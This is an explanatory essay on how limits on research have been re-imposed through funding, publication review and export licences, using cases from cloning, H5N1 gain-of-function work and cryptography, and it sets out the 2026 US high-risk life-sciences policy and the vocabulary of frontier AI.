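# Chokepoints for re-imposing scientific restraint: cloning, pathogen research, cryptography and frontier AI

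## What is a chokepoint, and when has a broken scientific limit been re-imposed?

A chokepoint is something that a line of research needs and that few parties control, so that withholding it stops or slows the work. Examples include grant money, a licence, or a material that only two companies make. Chokepoints matter most after a limit on research has failed. Once one laboratory has broken a limit that others observed, appeals to that limit are much less persuasive, and anyone who wants to restore it has to find something that the next experimenter cannot do without. Scientists and governments have tried this in human cloning and embryo editing, in research on dangerous pathogens, and in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. Whether a similar approach could hold back the most capable AI systems is now an open policy question.

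Restraint is a limit on research that scientists or governments observe by custom, rule or law. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), defines it more narrowly as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. His definition excludes moratoria, which Herzog and Parson define in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (2016) as temporary or provisional prohibitions of some specified activity. The two are not always distinct in practice. Cook-Deegan wrote that "moratorium" sometimes means "a ban I don't want to call a ban" in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the commission that advised President Clinton on cloning.

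A breach is an event after which the limit no longer holds by itself, either because someone has crossed it or because a discovery has removed the obstacle that made it easy to keep. Re-imposition is the attempt to make researchers observe the limit again, and a lever is any means of doing so: funding, publication, ethics review, supply, licensing or prohibition. Only some levers work through a chokepoint. A criminal law, for instance, threatens punishment after the act but does not restrict access to the materials needed for it.

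For example, someone who wants morphine needs a pharmacist, because few people are allowed to stock the drug, and the pharmacist will ask for a prescription. The stock of morphine is the chokepoint, the prescription rule is the lever, and the pharmacist is the gatekeeper, the party that can refuse access. A doctor who wants a patient to give up salt has no chokepoint to use, because every grocer sells it.

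### Four breaches

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, and by 1978 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had published a practical system. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and delivering it safely was a constant problem. Under the new scheme each user has a pair of mathematically related keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. This work broke the limit that official secrecy had placed on cryptography, which Kahn (1979), in *Cryptology Goes Public*, describes as having been largely a monopoly of governments. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States and protects American ones, wanted to restore that limit.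 Bomgardner, in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the agency's own history centre, recalls "a great deal of angst and foreboding" there. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, considered restricting the spread of a core of cryptologic information that came from outside government, but the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) records that he denied the agency had tried to suppress scholarly work.

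Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland on 5 July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was made by somatic cell nuclear transfer, which places the nucleus of a body cell in an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. *Dollymania*, Griffin's account from the institute that made her, reports that of 277 reconstructed eggs, 29 were fit to implant and one produced a lamb. Ian Wilmut and colleagues announced her in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (1997). Their work removed the technical barrier that had made a rule against cloning people seem unnecessary, though it broke no such rule. Within ten days of the announcement, Herzog and Parson report, Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked privately funded researchers to hold off voluntarily. BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, agreed in its *Support of Voluntary Moratorium*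 but urged him to oppose hasty laws that might also catch valuable laboratory work. That reservation separated reproductive cloning, which aims at a birth, from research cloning, which makes a cloned embryo only for study.

In late 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers showing that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. The work caused alarm because, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains, the virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread from person to person. The experiments were gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. The limit they tested was weak, because a system of oversight proposed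 in 2007 by an American advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, was still waiting for an official answer when the papers arrived, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* The board now voted unanimously to ask the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the work, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out that there was no precedent for holding back the submitted results of an approved, publicly funded project on these grounds. Some scientists went further and thought that nobody should do such experiments at all.

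In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He said he wanted to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene that the virus exploits to enter cells. This was heritable genome editing, in which a change made in an embryo can pass to that person's descendants. The limit on such changes was old and fairly explicit. In 1997 Cook-Deegan found that every country that had addressed inherited genetic changes had constrained them, Germany by criminal law, the United Kingdom through a licensing authority that could not permit them, and the United States through a committee that would "not at present entertain proposals". Chinese guidelines also ruled out editing embryos for reproduction. The organisers of the international summit where He presented his work called it irresponsible,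 Chinese scientists condemned it within days, and the health authorities ordered an investigation.

### Shared limits and a contested monopoly

Most biologists already accepted that nobody should clone or genetically edit a child, and their field had a precedent for collective restraint. In July 1974 a committee of eminent scientists asked colleagues worldwide to defer two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Some researchers doubted that the hazard justified a pause, but Herzog and Parson report that all of them observed it. In such a field, controls have to stop the outliers, and most researchers will usually help.

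Flu research fits this description less well. About forty influenza researchers declared a voluntary pause in January 2012, but Herzog and Parson judge from the researchers' statements that they saw the main problem as unfounded public fear, and used the pause to reassure people while keeping control inside the field. A limit that scientists observe for that reason is weaker than one they believe in.

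Cryptography had no shared limit to restore. Rules of secrecy were old (Kahn notes that Venice's Council of Ten could put to death a cryptologist who betrayed secrets), and American laws of 1933 and 1950 punished anyone who revealed official ones. But those rules protected government secrets, and Diffie and Hellman had revealed none, because they had worked out the idea themselves. Before computer networks created a demand for privacy, the cryptologists outside the NSA were a few hundred hobbyists with pencil-and-paper puzzles, so the agency's monopoly had held mainly because it had hardly any competitors. The NSA was therefore asking academics to accept a restraint they had never agreed to, and this was "re-imposing restraint" only from the government's point of view.

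The reasons for a limit also affect how long it can last. Recombinant DNA raised safety concerns that experiments could test. Within a few years, the evidence showed that the early guidelines had overestimated the danger, and officials relaxed them. Human cloning raised moral objections, which experiments can't settle. Clinton's commission nonetheless emphasized health risks to the child because its members struggled to agree on the ethics. That was convenient at the time, but it tied the limit to the argument most likely to weaken as cloning techniques improve.

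### What a lever can do

Asking whether a lever "worked" runs together several different results. There are at least five.

- It stops the work everywhere, in public and in secret. This is the hardest result to establish. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay offers the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, which ended because of treaties.
- It delays the work. Most of the recombinant DNA experiments that biologists deferred in 1974 could resume under safety rules after the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975.
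- It moves the work abroad. American limits on money for research with human embryonic stem cells left some scientists to choose, as Herzog and Parson put it, between abandoning promising research, relocating, and engaging in practices of uncertain legality.
- It drives the work into private or secret hands. When federal money for research on in vitro fertilisation dried up, Cook-Deegan writes, private centres carried on with clinical fees and donations. Congress's own technology office concluded in 1988 that the government had thrown away its most direct means of influencing the field.
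- It only records disapproval. A rule can name one technique so narrowly that the next technique falls outside it, after which the rule remains as a gesture and some paperwork.

One lever can produce several of these results at once. The American funding limits set back early-stage embryo research, which was too far from a marketable product to attract investors, and left the rest to private and state funding. Delay is a success when a limit is meant to buy time to assess a risk, but it is closer to a failure when the limit is a prohibition on moral grounds.

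A lever can also backfire, a risk none of the five covers. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues and journal editors to hold back new findings on nuclear fission. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Soviet physicists noticed that fewer fission papers were appearing in the *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation that a weapon was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act.

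### Why a missing experiment proves little

There has been no verified birth of a cloned human. Funding rules, laws and professional opinion have all been obstacles, but it is uncertain whether they prevented one, because nobody knows what would have happened without them.

There are other explanations for the absence of cloned people. In 1997 Cook-Deegan found it hard to imagine any urgent clinical reason to clone a person, and suggested that a moratorium might mainly serve to thwart "an egocentric billionaire". Cloning was also difficult. At Dolly's rate of success, one human birth would have taken hundreds of donated eggs and dozens of implanted embryos. When few people want to do something and almost nobody can, a ban on it will rarely be broken, even if the ban has no force.

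The same doubt applies to much larger examples. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) reviews three valuable practices that societies avoided or slowed: engineering the climate, building nuclear power stations, and deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines. The benefits at stake were worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, but much of that value would have gone to the public, and it is unclear how much any single company or government could have captured. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

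People can also overlook restraint that did occur. Abandoned technologies leave few traces, and Maas argues in the Verfassungsblog essay that people looking back tend to assume an unbuilt technology was never viable, even where fear of its risks or the terms of a treaty stopped its development. In one of his examples, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

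Secrecy can also make the published literature very poor evidence of what people know. By 1975, three employees of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, had developed the main methods of public-key cryptography, but none of this had appeared in the open literature. Bomgardner recounts that the agency disclosed the work only in 1997.

Better evidence comes from cases in which someone had both the motive and the means to proceed and then met the limit. Cook-Deegan describes an unusually clear one. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in San Francisco, isolated and copied the rat insulin gene, which several laboratories were racing to do. He used a carrier molecule that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. When he learned of the violation, he destroyed the bacteria that held the gene, then repeated the work with a certified carrier that was technically inferior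 and less safe. The rule delayed him by some weeks, and we know he would have gone ahead without it because he had already done the work once. Evidence this direct is rare. More often the evidence is refused applications, cancelled grants, or a comparison between countries that had the lever and countries that did not.

### The vocabulary of AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A system at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next, so a rule that names today's systems will not cover their successors.

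Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes mainly from specialised chips in large, expensive data centres. Korzekwa expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better to AI if powerful AI needs big facilities and easily tracked equipment. But he warns that a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and developers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOPs. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 300 years to perform 10²⁵ of them. Ten thousand such chips, working together at full speed, would need about twelve days.

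Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and they are computed during training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training. Copying the weights takes far less effort than producing them, and a developer who has published them cannot recall the copies.

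## Can funders stop a line of research?

A funder can stop the work it pays for, and a large one can also influence a good deal of other work. The American government has used its funding to restrain research on human embryos since the 1990s and on dangerous pathogens since 2014. Its latest policy, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Institutions that break the policy's rules can lose federal life-science funds for up to five years.

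### How a grant binds a laboratory

A research grant works much like a contract. An agency offers money on stated terms, and the university accepts them on behalf of the scientist doing the work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, imposes its biosafety rules through these terms. In a table of proposed changes, NIH (2026) describes its current rules for recombinant and synthetic DNA as a "term and condition of award". They descend from the rules that Axel Ullrich broke in 1977 in his work on the rat insulin gene. A university has to follow the current rules because it accepted the money, since no federal statute requires it to.

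Agencies also want institutions to promise compliance in writing. Under a draft policy open for comment until 19 October 2026, an authorised representative of each institution would have to sign an assurance, which NIH would approve for four years at a time. An institution that later breached the policy would be breaking that promise, and its assurance might count as a false statement to the government.

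The penalty can reach well beyond the offending project. Suppose a university holds three hundred federal grants and one laboratory breaks the terms of one of them. The university loses little if the agency can cancel only that grant, but if the agency can cut off the others too, the university and its other researchers have a reason to care what that laboratory does. The agency then needs few inspectors of its own, because the university does much of the monitoring. The threat works only on institutions with funding to lose, so a company that has never applied for a federal grant can ignore it.

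### The 2014 pause and the panel that followed

In October 2014, more than two years after the H5N1 papers were published, the Obama administration paused federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the viruses behind SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. It asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily. The pause is usually said to have halted about twenty projects, roughly half of which NIH later exempted, so perhaps ten were delayed by about three years. Officials had wanted a delay so they could assess the risks, but this one affected few projects in a large field.

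In *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, Britschgi (2025) charges that NIH's infectious-disease institute kept funding gain-of-function work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China even during the pause. NIH officials have denied that this work met the definition then in force. Whoever is right, a funding pause stops only the projects that someone classifies as covered, and in this case the funder decided which projects were covered.

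In 2017, the first Trump administration replaced the pause with a review framework. Funding could resume, provided that a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, had weighed the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments. According to Britschgi, the panel reviewed only a handful and let almost all of them go ahead unmodified. The number may be low because researchers stopped proposing the work, because there was never much of it, or because funding agencies kept it from the panel. The agencies could easily do so, since the panel relied on them to refer projects.

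In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a policy to replace the 2017 framework, merging it with two older policies on research open to misuse. The new policy was meant to clarify which experiments needed review by the department, though Britschgi notes that it still left the funding agencies to decide which ones qualified. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it.

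### Executive Order 14292

The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that the order gave OSTP 120 days to produce a new policy. In the meantime, OSTP was to guide agencies in suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the United States and ending support for it in "countries of concern" such as China and in other countries with inadequate oversight. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

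NIH moved quickly at first, announcing on 7 May that it would accept no new applications for such work. In June it turned to existing awards. According to a University of Maine summary that quotes the terms, NIH would terminate support for the foreign projects that the order singled out and suspend support for all other projects that met the definition, at least until the new policy was in place.

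In July NIH suspended funding for 40 projects. Britschgi reports that critics of gain-of-function research were as unhappy with the list as anyone. It included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public and arguably fell outside the definition, but almost no virology. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a long-standing opponent of such experiments, accused the officials in charge of virology grants of having "simply nullified the executive order" by failing to report their own projects. He said that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses should have been on the list. NIH described itself as a strong supporter of the order. The objections from both camps suggest that the definition was hard to apply, or that some of the people applying it did not want to. Either problem would make it harder for funders to stop a line of research.

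OSTP then missed its deadlines. A revised policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA was due in early August 2025, and the gain-of-function policy was due on 2 September. Neither had appeared when Britschgi wrote in mid-September. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist whom NIH had hired to advise on the policy and let go in August, saw no practical reason for the delay. He told Britschgi that the internal arguments were mostly about how much the public would get to see and whether parts of the government could bypass the process on national security grounds. The gain-of-function policy came out more than ten months late.

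### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The United States Government (2026) dated its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July. It replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier ones behind it. Those frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, as Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, points out, whereas the new one starts from what an experiment might produce. It names seven outcomes:

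1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine against it;
3. making it resist useful drugs and other treatments, or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. generating or reconstituting an agent that is eradicated or extinct.

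The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals, or serious damage to agriculture, the economy or national security.

Whether a project is forbidden or only needs review depends on how likely a listed outcome is. Research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" such an outcome is dangerous gain-of-function research, and no federal agency may fund it. Research that "could potentially result in" one is *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, which an agency may fund after review. An outcome counts as potential only if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", so one that is possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. The definitions give no number or example to separate a non-trivial likelihood from a substantial risk, although that boundary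 determines whether an agency may fund the work.

Before applying for money, the principal investigator must decide whether the project falls into either category and attest to the answer in writing. If it might, the investigator and an institutional committee of at least five qualified members carry out an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency is then interested in funding the project, they must give the agency a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan, including changes that will keep the experiment out of the prohibited category.

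These papers go to a single "independent third-party review body" for the whole government, which the agencies must set up by 18 October 2026. Its members are to be officials and experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement, without conflicts of interest. It should normally answer within 90 days, or within 30 if an emergency or national security justifies an expedited review. Its independence is limited because the funding agencies create it and its answer is only a recommendation to the agency that wants to fund the research. Britschgi reported in 2025 that fully independent oversight, outside the department that funds the research, would require an act of Congress.

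The policy also permits potential research after a review that depends on a risk mitigation plan, but it defines that plan to exclude any that would allow dangerous or potential research to take place. Taken literally, this definition would leave the review with nothing to approve. The drafters probably meant that the plan must change the project until it no longer falls into either category, but the agencies will have to settle that in their guidance.

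### Audits and penalties

A scientist who attests that a project lies outside the categories makes a negative attestation. If nobody checked these, the old weakness of relying on referral would return. Agencies must therefore look for cases that scientists and institutions have missed, and the review body may audit up to 25% of all negative attestations at random each year. At that rate, a false attestation would have a one in four chance of being audited, and a laboratory that made three would have a 58% chance of having at least one audited (1 − 0.75³). But the policy sets no minimum, so a review body with a small staff could audit almost none and still comply.

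An investigator who finds that a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop it immediately and report it within 24 hours. If an investigator fails to recognise and report such work, or otherwise breaks the oversight rules, agencies may revoke current funding and bar the investigator or the whole institution from federal life-science money for up to five years. They may also treat an employee's violation as the employer's.

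A further clause exposes institutions to the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government, under which a defendant can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. Private whistleblowers can bring such cases and keep a share of the proceeds, which gives a laboratory's junior staff, who know what experiments are done there, a financial reason to report a false attestation. A plaintiff must show that the falsehood was "material", meaning roughly that it could have influenced the decision to pay. The 2026 policy has recipients confirm in advance that compliance is material. This makes the defence harder but doesn't settle the matter, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that the government's own label is relevant but not decisive.

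Most of this has not yet been put into practice. One section of the policy gives agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to institutions, while another gives each agency 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue its own implementing guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's notice to grant-holders, uses the shorter period. In early September 2026, NIH's web page *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed no such guidance, and the flagged projects were still on hold, more than a year after the June 2025 notice. The notice provides for projects that turn out to be only "potential" cases to resume through review. Until the guidance and the review body exist, the temporary suspension serves in place of the permanent rule.

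### Is the definition too broad?

Microbiologists object that the policy will stop useful research along with the dangerous kind. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that the policy "broadly defines several categories of research that, if shut down, will impede" the response to outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a prohibition on research to detect, prevent and treat illness. Infectious-disease experts interviewed for Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) had similar worries about preparedness.

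The policy's wording gives them some grounds. UCLA (2026) advised its researchers that the policy as issued applies to all biological agents used in life-science research. Scientists often adapt a human virus to mice to test a vaccine, which changes the virus's host range, the fifth outcome on the list. Most such work should fall outside the policy because it could not cause serious harm to society, but the scientist has to make and sign that judgement, and the institution's funding is at risk if it is wrong. A cautious university lawyer may well advise against borderline projects that the government would have allowed. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that some supporters of tighter rules also fear that the vague wording could complicate matters.

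ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the HHS office for preparedness and response, defends the policy as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued in the Wall Street Journal that some categories of research are too risky to pursue at all, that the whole biomedical enterprise must monitor risk, and that researchers, institutions and funders must be accountable for it. When the order was signed in 2025, he had gone further and denied that such research protects anyone from pandemics. The policy also says that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products and countermeasures, and that reviewers should weigh a project's contribution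 to them against its possible harms.

Bhattacharya's principles support a strict rule, but they don't answer the complaint about vagueness. A single standard can still be unclear, and the 40 suspensions of 2025 had already included low-risk bacterial work while reportedly missing the virology that the order was about. The advantage of a broad definition is that scientists can't avoid it by switching to an unlisted pathogen. Whether that is worth the lost research depends largely on guidance the agencies have yet to write.

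### When the government only declines to pay

In the United States, bans on federal funding for human embryo research and cloning left privately funded work legal under federal law. Since 1996 Congress has attached the Dickey-Wicker amendment to the yearly law that funds HHS. It forbids the department to pay for the creation of human embryos for research, or for research that destroys them. President Clinton's March 1997 order on human cloning covered every federal agency, but it too withheld only money. Neither measure made anything a crime, so a company or clinic with its own money could go on creating and destroying embryos, subject to state law, and no federal body licensed the research.

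Private money then paid for some of the most important work in the field. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells with support from Geron, a biotechnology company, in laboratory space separate from his federally funded projects. The following year HHS's lawyers concluded that the rider did not forbid grants for research on such cells if someone else had paid for the step that destroyed the embryo. The ban therefore moved that step into private hands, where federal funders could not set conditions, but left them able to fund later research on the cells.

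The 1997 order does little to explain why no children have been cloned. The people who later announced plans to clone a child were private operators who did not depend on federal grants, so they lost no funding. The order did keep reproductive cloning out of federally funded university laboratories, but few scientists there wanted to attempt it.

### Private and foreign money

The 2026 policy is meant to avoid this outcome by attaching conditions to federal grants that also cover research funded by others. An institution that receives any federal life-science money must evaluate all its life-science research against the policy's definitions, whoever funds it. Each year, it must also report any dangerous or potential gain-of-function work with non-federal funding to its main federal funder. The law firm Butler Snow has advised institutions to start preparing for these duties before the guidance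 arrives. But a duty to report is weaker than a prohibition, and federal influence weakens further as research moves away from federal funding.

| Who pays, and where | What the 2026 policy does |
|---|---|
| Federal agency, American laboratory | Prohibits dangerous work and requires review of potential cases |
| Private funder, institution with federal life-science grants | Requires the institution to identify and report the work; encourages it to stop dangerous work |
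| Private funder, institution without federal grants | Encourages equivalent oversight; a refusal may count against later applications |
| Federal agency, country or institution of concern | Prohibits all life-science research |
| Federal agency, other foreign laboratory | Requires proof of adequate oversight and bars the prohibited categories |
| Foreign funder, foreign laboratory | Has no hold |

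A university that wants to keep its grants will probably refuse most private money for prohibited work, even though the policy only encourages it to. A company funded by investors has no such reason to refuse, and funders would have limited leverage over frontier AI for the same reason, since private investors largely finance it. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2025 that privately funded biology was generally outside federal policy, except for the possession, use and transfer of certain listed agents and toxins, which federal law regulates. The 2026 prohibition also does not cover purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern, though OSTP is to convene a group to monitor research that combines biology with AI.

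While an American agency funds a laboratory abroad, it can demand reports, set safety terms and threaten to stop the money. If it withdraws, it no longer supports the risky work, but it loses those powers, and another government can take over the project. Ebright feared in 2025 that the new rules would cover only China and other countries of concern, and argued that the research is just as dangerous in the United States. The final policy covers research in those countries and in the United States, but only where federal money is involved.

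The drafters acknowledge in their first footnote that stopping all such research by American entities will take "additional statutory action". A working group of agencies is to explore regulation or legislation that would cover private funding. In May 2025 several bills were before Congress, including the Risky Research Review Act, which would create a board within the executive branch to review high-risk projects. According to the Congressional Research Service, the board would review proposals for federal funding, so the bill would make federal review stricter but would not cover privately funded research.

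## Can journals hold back a result once it exists?

Editors can refuse a paper no matter who paid for the research, so they have some influence over scientists whom no funding agency can reach. But by the time a manuscript arrives, the experiment is over, and the authors' colleagues, their funder and perhaps a conference audience already know the result. Editors have delayed papers, asked authors to change them and denied some authors the credit of publication, but they have rarely kept a result from getting out.

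### What an editor controls

Scientists need journals mainly for credit. A paper in *Nature* or *Science* helps its authors win jobs and grants and establishes that they were first, and few other journals can offer as much. Journals also bring results to a wide readership, though newspapers and websites can do that too. Editors decide how much technical detail to print. They normally want enough for other laboratories to repeat the experiment and check it, but they may want less if someone could misuse the method.

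*Dual dual-use research of concern* advises editors to consider modifying or refusing a paper if its potential harm outweighs its benefit to society. In the best-known cases before 2011, editors published anyway. In 2002, *Science* printed a report on the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus, and a member of Congress then accused the journal of publishing a blueprint for terrorists (Enemark, 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*). In 2005, the American government referred two papers on the 1918 pandemic flu virus to its new biosecurity board, which agreed that they should be published.

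### The H5N1 papers

The board decided differently in 2011. NIH, which had funded both H5N1 projects, gave it the manuscripts in October and on 20 December announced the board's advice to leave out the experimental details. The board also wanted the authors to say more about the purpose of the research and their safety precautions. The official statements in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) describe this advice as non-binding. They also record a government promise to work on a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need.

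Neither editor liked the idea of cutting details from the papers. According to Enemark, Philip Campbell of *Nature* called it essential for public health that flu researchers have the full details. Bruce Alberts of *Science* said many of them had a genuine need to know, especially those already working with related strains. Both journals held the papers back while the argument continued.

The flu researchers' voluntary pause began on 20 January 2012 and was meant to last 60 days. It covered experiments to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, and any work with strains that already did. NIH and other American agencies said they would observe it too. The pause lasted until January 2013, according to *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015). It restrained future experiments, which the editors had no power to do, and it outlasted the dispute over the papers by about seven months.

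In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, among them the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. Under tight security they read the full and cut versions. They agreed that publishing the cut versions was not viable and preferred full publication, but only after a safety review and an effort to explain the work to the public.

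The biosecurity board (NSABB) met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought that neither paper would help anyone do harm in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The six dissenters concluded from the same revised Fouchier manuscript that his virus seemed as dangerous as the strain he had started from. The board therefore disagreed about what the paper showed as well as how much secrecy was justified.

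The board's members also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds and people. The minority thought surveillance was too poor to make much use of them soon, and that watching for these particular mutations might distract from others arising in nature. Outsiders could not fully check the reasons for the reversal because the board had also considered unpublished data on the virus and a classified security briefing.

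The American government accepted the board's advice in April. Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2012 and Fouchier's in *Science* in June. The dispute delayed both papers by some months and changed their text.

### Why nobody published the cut versions

Partial publication would have required someone to decide who could see the withheld details. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* points out that one of the laboratories was in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international, and that no authority was able and willing to make that decision. Partial publication would also have required a secure way to send the details to laboratories and health ministries around the world, and some assurance that hundreds of recipients would keep them confidential. The WHO meeting judged that nobody could set this up quickly.

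American rules made it harder for journals to withhold results. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that, under a 1985 presidential directive, the government either classifies fundamental research or leaves scientists free to publish it. Classification was impractical here because the scientists had done the work in unclassified laboratories. Anything the journals left out would have fallen under American export control, and *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* notes that this would have blocked the information from health officials abroad. Some of those officials worked in the countries that supplied the virus samples. A 2011 international agreement promised such countries a share in the benefits of research on their samples, and withholding the results could have made them less willing to send more.

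The WHO participants also argued that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, because the methods were not new. But if experts could fill the gaps, legitimate experts would have lost little from the cuts. The board was also worried about non-experts. One member, David Franz, said he did not want to give useful information to "amateurs" or terrorists. Fouchier replied that people with bad intentions could find the methods elsewhere. Enemark answers that a paper gathers scattered information and explains it, so the reader needs less time and skill, though he adds that people without the right organisation may fail even with a full recipe.

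Partial publication can work when little is left out and someone has a clear reason to publish the rest later. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published reports on what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin but left out the gene sequence, because no treatment was known to work against it. That reason no longer applied once tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked. For the H5N1 papers, there was no comparable event after which the withheld details could be released.

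Enemark proposes a licence for "targeted export", under which a government would approve a list of named recipients and only they would receive the findings, in full. He concedes that this would help the scientists' careers less than publication would, so they might well resist it.

### An export licence for a manuscript

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. Many Dutch officials wanted to block his paper but had no law designed for that, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). They turned to export control, which requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical information out of a country. European Union rules from 2009 list highly pathogenic bird flu viruses among items with both civil and military uses, and cover technical information sent abroad electronically.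 *Science* is an American journal, so sending it the manuscript counted as an export. No European government had applied the rules to a scientific paper before.

Henk Bleker, the responsible state secretary, told the Dutch lower house on 19 April 2012 that the export licence requirement was not a publication ban (Tweede Kamer, 2012). For Fouchier the difference was small, since exporting the paper without a licence could bring up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. He at first planned to publish without one, as the CIDRAP News headline *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* indicates. He then applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April.

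Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, challenged the requirement in court. It claimed the rules' exemptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem rejected both claims. It read the exemptions narrowly because the rules exist to stop the spread of weapons. It held that making the virus airborne was a practical goal, and that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. It also found that Fouchier had gone beyond known methods, and took the willingness of *Science* to publish him as a sign of that. On this reasoning, almost any paper original enough for a leading journal would not qualify for the public-domain exemption.

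In mid-2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled the judgment on procedural grounds. Erasmus had no case to bring because it had applied for a licence and received it, and so had suffered no harm. The court did not decide whether the government had been entitled to demand the licence. Van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that anyone who wants to test the rule should go to court before applying. The government considered its system unaffected by the ruling. That October, in answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD)*, 2015), it told researchers to check whether they need a licence before they publish.

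A licence requirement is stronger than an editor's refusal, because the author can't escape it by switching to another foreign journal and the government can prosecute anyone who ignores it. But it has large gaps. After the 2013 ruling, Fouchier told CIDRAP News that it would not affect his plans for H7N9, another bird flu, because that virus was not on the European list. Van der Bruggen noted that publishing in a journal based inside the European Union might formally need no licence, even though readers elsewhere could see the paper online within minutes. And Fouchier had already announced his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The government granted his licence, so we don't know how well a refusal would have held.

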